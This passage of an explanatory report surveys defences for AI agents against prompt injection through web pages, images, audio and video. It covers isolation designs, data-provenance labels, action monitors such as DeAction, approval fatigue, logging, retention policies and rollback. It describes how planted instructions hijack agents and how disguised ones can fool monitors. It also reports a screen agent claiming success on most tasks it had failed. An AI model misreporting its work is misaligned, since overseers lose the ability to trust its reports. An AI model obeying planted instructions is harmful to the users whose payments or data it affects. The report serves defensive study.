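Secure-CUA completed 53.6% of 400 ordinary website tasks, averaged over three models and five runs, compared with 55.1% for the unprotected agent and 13.2% for the CaMeL-based one. It used 10% more tokens than the unprotected agent and took about three times as long. The change in completion rate varied widely by model and website; one combination lost 13.4 percentage points, while another gained 20.4.

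These tests contained no attacks. Choudhary and colleagues prove that the design is secure if everything an attacker controls is labelled "untrusted". They wrote the labelling rules by hand for the test websites. A company would need rules for every site its agent visits, and one mislabelled advertisement would void the guarantee. Masking is also less useful for a photographed receipt, because the whole picture is untrusted and the assistant needs the information in it.

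### Tracking where data came from

Separation doesn't ensure that the data is true. If the user asks the agent to pay an invoice, a false account number can reach the payment the same way the real one would. Software can prevent this by copying an uploaded file's source label to every value the agent takes from the file, and blocking payments to account numbers that came from an emailed picture.

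*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) reports that CaMeL can enforce such rules on the data passed into tool calls, but that CaMeL's guarantee doesn't automatically hold when several protected agents work together. Foerster and colleagues left these rules out of their screenshot tests because it is hard to write a rule about a click without knowing what the click will do.

Labels can also become too restrictive. A value computed from several sources should take the label of the least trusted one, so a summary of a hundred emails counts as untrusted if one sender is unknown. Unless someone can approve exceptions, the agent may soon have no data it can act on.

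A voice assistant's microphone records all nearby speech together, so it can pick up speech planted by a bystander. Liu and colleagues built a defence that separates overlapping voices and checks whether they belong to the same speaker, without needing a stored sample of the user's voice. Its detection accuracy was as high as 96%, but false alarms rose when many people were talking, so it might work poorly at gatherings such as family dinners.

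### Comparing the action with the request

Even a permitted tool with correctly labelled data can do something the user didn't want. A runtime monitor can catch this if it has enough context. Suppose an employee asks the expense assistant to enter a $90 receipt.

| What the monitor compares | What it could miss without it |
|---|---|
| The user's request | The assistant deletes an old entry, which nobody asked for |
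| The media, as the model received them | The assistant enters $900 for the $90 receipt |
| The exact proposed action | The assistant describes the entry correctly but submits a different one |
| The destination | The assistant enters the right amount in a colleague's account |

The monitor in *HARDE* (2026) receives the request, the history and the proposed tool call with its details. It allows or blocks the call and gives a suspicion score from 0 to 100. Reading information doesn't count as suspicious in itself, but unjustified changes and unsupported effects outside the system do.

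*When Actions Go Off-Task* (Ning, Jones and colleagues, 2026) presents DeAction, a monitor for screen agents that also receives the current screenshot. A quick check approves actions that are clearly part of the task. For the rest, a fuller analysis looks for planted instructions, works out what the action would do, predicts the outcome and compares it with the user's aim. If the action doesn't fit, DeAction explains the problem to the agent, which can revise its action up to three times.

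| Agent | Attacks that succeeded, without → with DeAction | Ordinary tasks completed, without → with DeAction |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 60% → 6% | 42.9% → 40.7% |
| OpenAI's computer-use agent | 42% → 4% | 26.0% → 30.7% |
| OpenCUA-72B | 32% → 2% | 39.0% → 39.6% |

These are large reductions with little or no loss of ordinary work. The attack rates are all multiples of 2%, which suggests there were only about 50 attack tasks, so the difference between 2% and 6% may be two tasks. The attacks also came from an existing collection, not from people trying to fool DeAction. Ning and colleagues found that well-disguised instructions could deceive the monitor, which reads the same screen as the agent.

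False alarms are harder to judge. DeAction's published scores imply that, on a set of recorded actions, it wrongly flagged about 7% of appropriate actions when it ran on GPT-5.1 Thinking and about 25% when it ran on the faster GPT-5.1 Instant, which the researchers used in the live tests. Those recordings contain many attacks and mistakes, so ordinary work may produce fewer false alarms. Most flags led to a revised action rather than a dead end, but the checks took 7.2 of the 28.1 seconds in an average step.

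A warning in the agent's own instructions needs no second model, but it protects much less than one. On OpenCUA-72B, a warning about planted instructions lowered the attack success rate only from 32% to 24%. *SEAM* (2026) tested a related weakness, in which an action is harmful because of facts the agent has seen on separate screens. Telling the agent to check before acting cut the rate of harmful actions from 78% to 56%, but it also lowered the completion rate on harmless tasks from 98% to 93%. A monitor that receives only the latest screenshot would also have trouble with such cases, because it lacks the facts from earlier screens.

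### When people approve by habit

Many systems ask a person to approve actions that are expensive or hard to reverse. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of those prompts probably concern safe commands, so the high approval rate doesn't by itself show that users are careless.

In a test with 1,053 dangerous commands, human testers stopped 143 (13.6%) and Anthropic's automatic classifier stopped 937 (89%), according to the blog Hyrax. People stopped about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic wants customers to use the classifier, so it has an interest in this result, but the decline is what one would expect from people who are tired of clicking "approve".

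Hyrax also reports that users reject 39% of the agent's plans, and infers that they read plans more carefully than individual prompts, but plans may just give them more to disagree with. Still, it makes sense to ask users for approval rarely and about whole tasks. The request also has to be short enough to read, which rules out showing them the 213-line plans of the CaMeL-based agent.

Those approvers could at least read the command. With media, a careful person can approve the wrong action because the model received a different version of the file from the one they saw, or because the question is misleading. Gemini's voice assistant, for example, read out a harmless question while the screen showed the real one. The approval screen should show the picture as the model received it, the exact action, the destination and the source of each important value. Ordinary software should fill in these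 details from its own records, not from the agent's summary.

A useful approval question would be "Pay $4,800 to an account this supplier has never used? The account number comes from the attached picture." The approver can check that against the supplier's file, whereas "Continue with the invoice?" gives them nothing to check.

### What to record

After an incident, investigators have to work out which part of the system failed. They can do that only if the company saved the evidence beforehand.

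| Record | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|
| The original file, its source and arrival time | Whether the attack was in the file, and who supplied it |
| The exact version the model received, including the selected video frames | Whether resizing or conversion changed the content |
| Versions of the model, decoder, instructions and settings | Whether an update caused the failure, and how to reproduce it |
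| Detector scores and the thresholds at the time | Whether a check nearly caught the attack or saw nothing unusual |
| Tool calls, results and approvals | What the system did, and what the approver saw |

The log should also include the model's output, because the same input may produce a different answer next time. The agent should not be able to edit the log. A hash, a short code computed from a file, lets investigators confirm that the saved file hasn't changed.

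Keeping these images and recordings poses a greater privacy risk than keeping most text. A photographed receipt may show a card number or the face of someone at the next table. A recording may contain the voices of people who never used the product, and a voice can identify a person even if they say nothing private. Blurring the picture or keeping only a transcript protects people better, but may remove the perturbation or second voice that investigators are looking for.

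A reasonable compromise is to delete the media after a short time and keep hashes, scores and actions for longer. Investigators can then confirm that a file somebody gives them is the one the system processed, but they can't recover a deleted picture from its hash. The company can also keep media longer when they led to a payment or another action with lasting effects.

### Anthropic's 30-day rule

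Anthropic had agreed with some corporate customers to keep none of their data. When it released Claude Fable 5, it ended this arrangement by default for its most capable models. According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, the policy took effect on 9 June 2026 and requires prompts and outputs to be kept for 30 days, including on other companies' cloud platforms. Anthropic's reason is that some misuse becomes visible only across many requests.

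Anthropic's staff can't read the retained conversations by default. A small group of approved reviewers can read them through a controlled process, for example after an automatic flag, and a tamper-proof log records each access. Anthropic automatically deletes conversations after 30 days unless they have been flagged or the law requires it to keep them. Anthropic's *Covered Models* gives the period as "at least 30 days" and lists Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 along with the matching Mythos models. Anthropic may keep individual users' chats that break its usage policy for up to two years, and the safety scores for up to seven.

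Customers in regulated industries objected. In September, Anthropic announced an alternative in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. The monitoring data is stored in cloud storage that the customer controls, under the customer's own encryption keys. Automated systems still analyse the data, but alerts go to the customer's staff, and Anthropic's employees don't review the conversations. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* that a public beta was available by late November.

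The headline of CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* overstates the change. Anthropic still lists 30-day retention as the default for all these models, and offers eligible customers an exemption for the Fable models until they can move to the new system. CX Today also reports that OpenAI has announced a way to monitor for misuse without retaining customers' prompts and outputs.

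A company still needs its own log with either version of Anthropic's system. Anthropic designed the system to detect misuse, and its alerts contain no prompts or responses, so the customer's staff have to find the picture or recording themselves. A 30-day retention period may also be too short. If a supplier first complains about a missing payment after 45 days, staff can no longer check an invoice picture that was deleted on day 30.

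### From alarm to repair

An agent's own report is a poor alarm. Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2026), in *CURA*, ran a screen agent on 361 tasks. It failed 71 of them, and in 64 of those it claimed success. Their monitor looks for signs of trouble in the agent's behaviour, such as unexpected screens or repeated changes of approach, and adds them up:

$$W_t = \max(0,\ W_{t-1} + S_t - 0.5)$$

*S<sub>t</sub>* measures how unusual step *t* is, and *W<sub>t</sub>* is the running total after a fixed amount is subtracted from each score. If that amount is 0.5, three steps that each score 1.5 bring the total to 1, then 2, then 3, and a less unusual step that scores −0.5 lowers it to 2. The monitor raises an alarm when the total reaches a threshold. It caught 42% of failures, typically 31 steps before the end, with false alarms on 6.6% of successful runs.

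Kumar and colleagues didn't test their monitor against attackers. The monitor is weak on failures that happen quickly and quietly, and an agent that smoothly carries out an attacker's instructions might look much like one doing its job. Its threshold also needs recalibrating whenever the agent's normal behaviour changes.

A company should also watch for changes across all its traffic, separately for each modality. Suppose a service receives 10,000 pictures a day and its detector normally flags 1% of them, or 100. That number would vary by about 10 from day to day by chance, so 150 flags would be a clear warning. If the service also receives a million text messages and flags 1% of those, the same 50 extra flags would be too few to notice in the combined total of about 10,100. A rise in flags may come from an attack, a decoder update or a new kind of receipt, which is another reason to record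 versions.

If an update caused the problem, engineers can return to the previous version. They should restore the model, decoder, resizing settings and detector thresholds together, because a threshold tuned for one model may fail on another. If the old decoder has a known security flaw, restoring it would bring the flaw back. Rollback also doesn't undo what the agent has done, so staff still have to recall payments and remove false entries from its memory.

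Switching off only image input may be better when the attack comes through images and nobody yet knows why it works. Employees could type in their expenses while engineers investigate. The switch has to block every route for images, including PDF pages, web addresses and screenshots the agent takes. The company should practise this in advance, since a product built around photographs may have no working form for typed entries.

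The company then adds the attack to its test collection, preferably with several variants and some harmless files that look similar. Without the harmless files, engineers may fix the problem by blocking everything that resembles the original. If the file shows a real person or contains their voice, testers can recreate the attack with invented details, provided they check that the copy still triggers the original failure in the old version of the system.

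### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be appropriately accurate, robust and secure against cyberattacks, including poisoned training data and inputs designed to cause mistakes. High-risk systems include some that screen job applicants or assess people's credit, but probably not an ordinary expense assistant. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July. The high-risk duties now apply from 2 December 2027 for standalone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to the legal blog Data Protection Report (2026). The Slovenian regulator AKOS confirms the 2027 date.

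The relevant US state laws cover the companies that develop the most advanced models, not every business that uses one. California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require large frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, to report within 72 hours. Illinois's SB 315 will require annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028. California's definition of a critical incident centres on deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks, so a single fraudulent payment would normally fall outside it. None of these laws specifies a test for attacks through images, sound or video.
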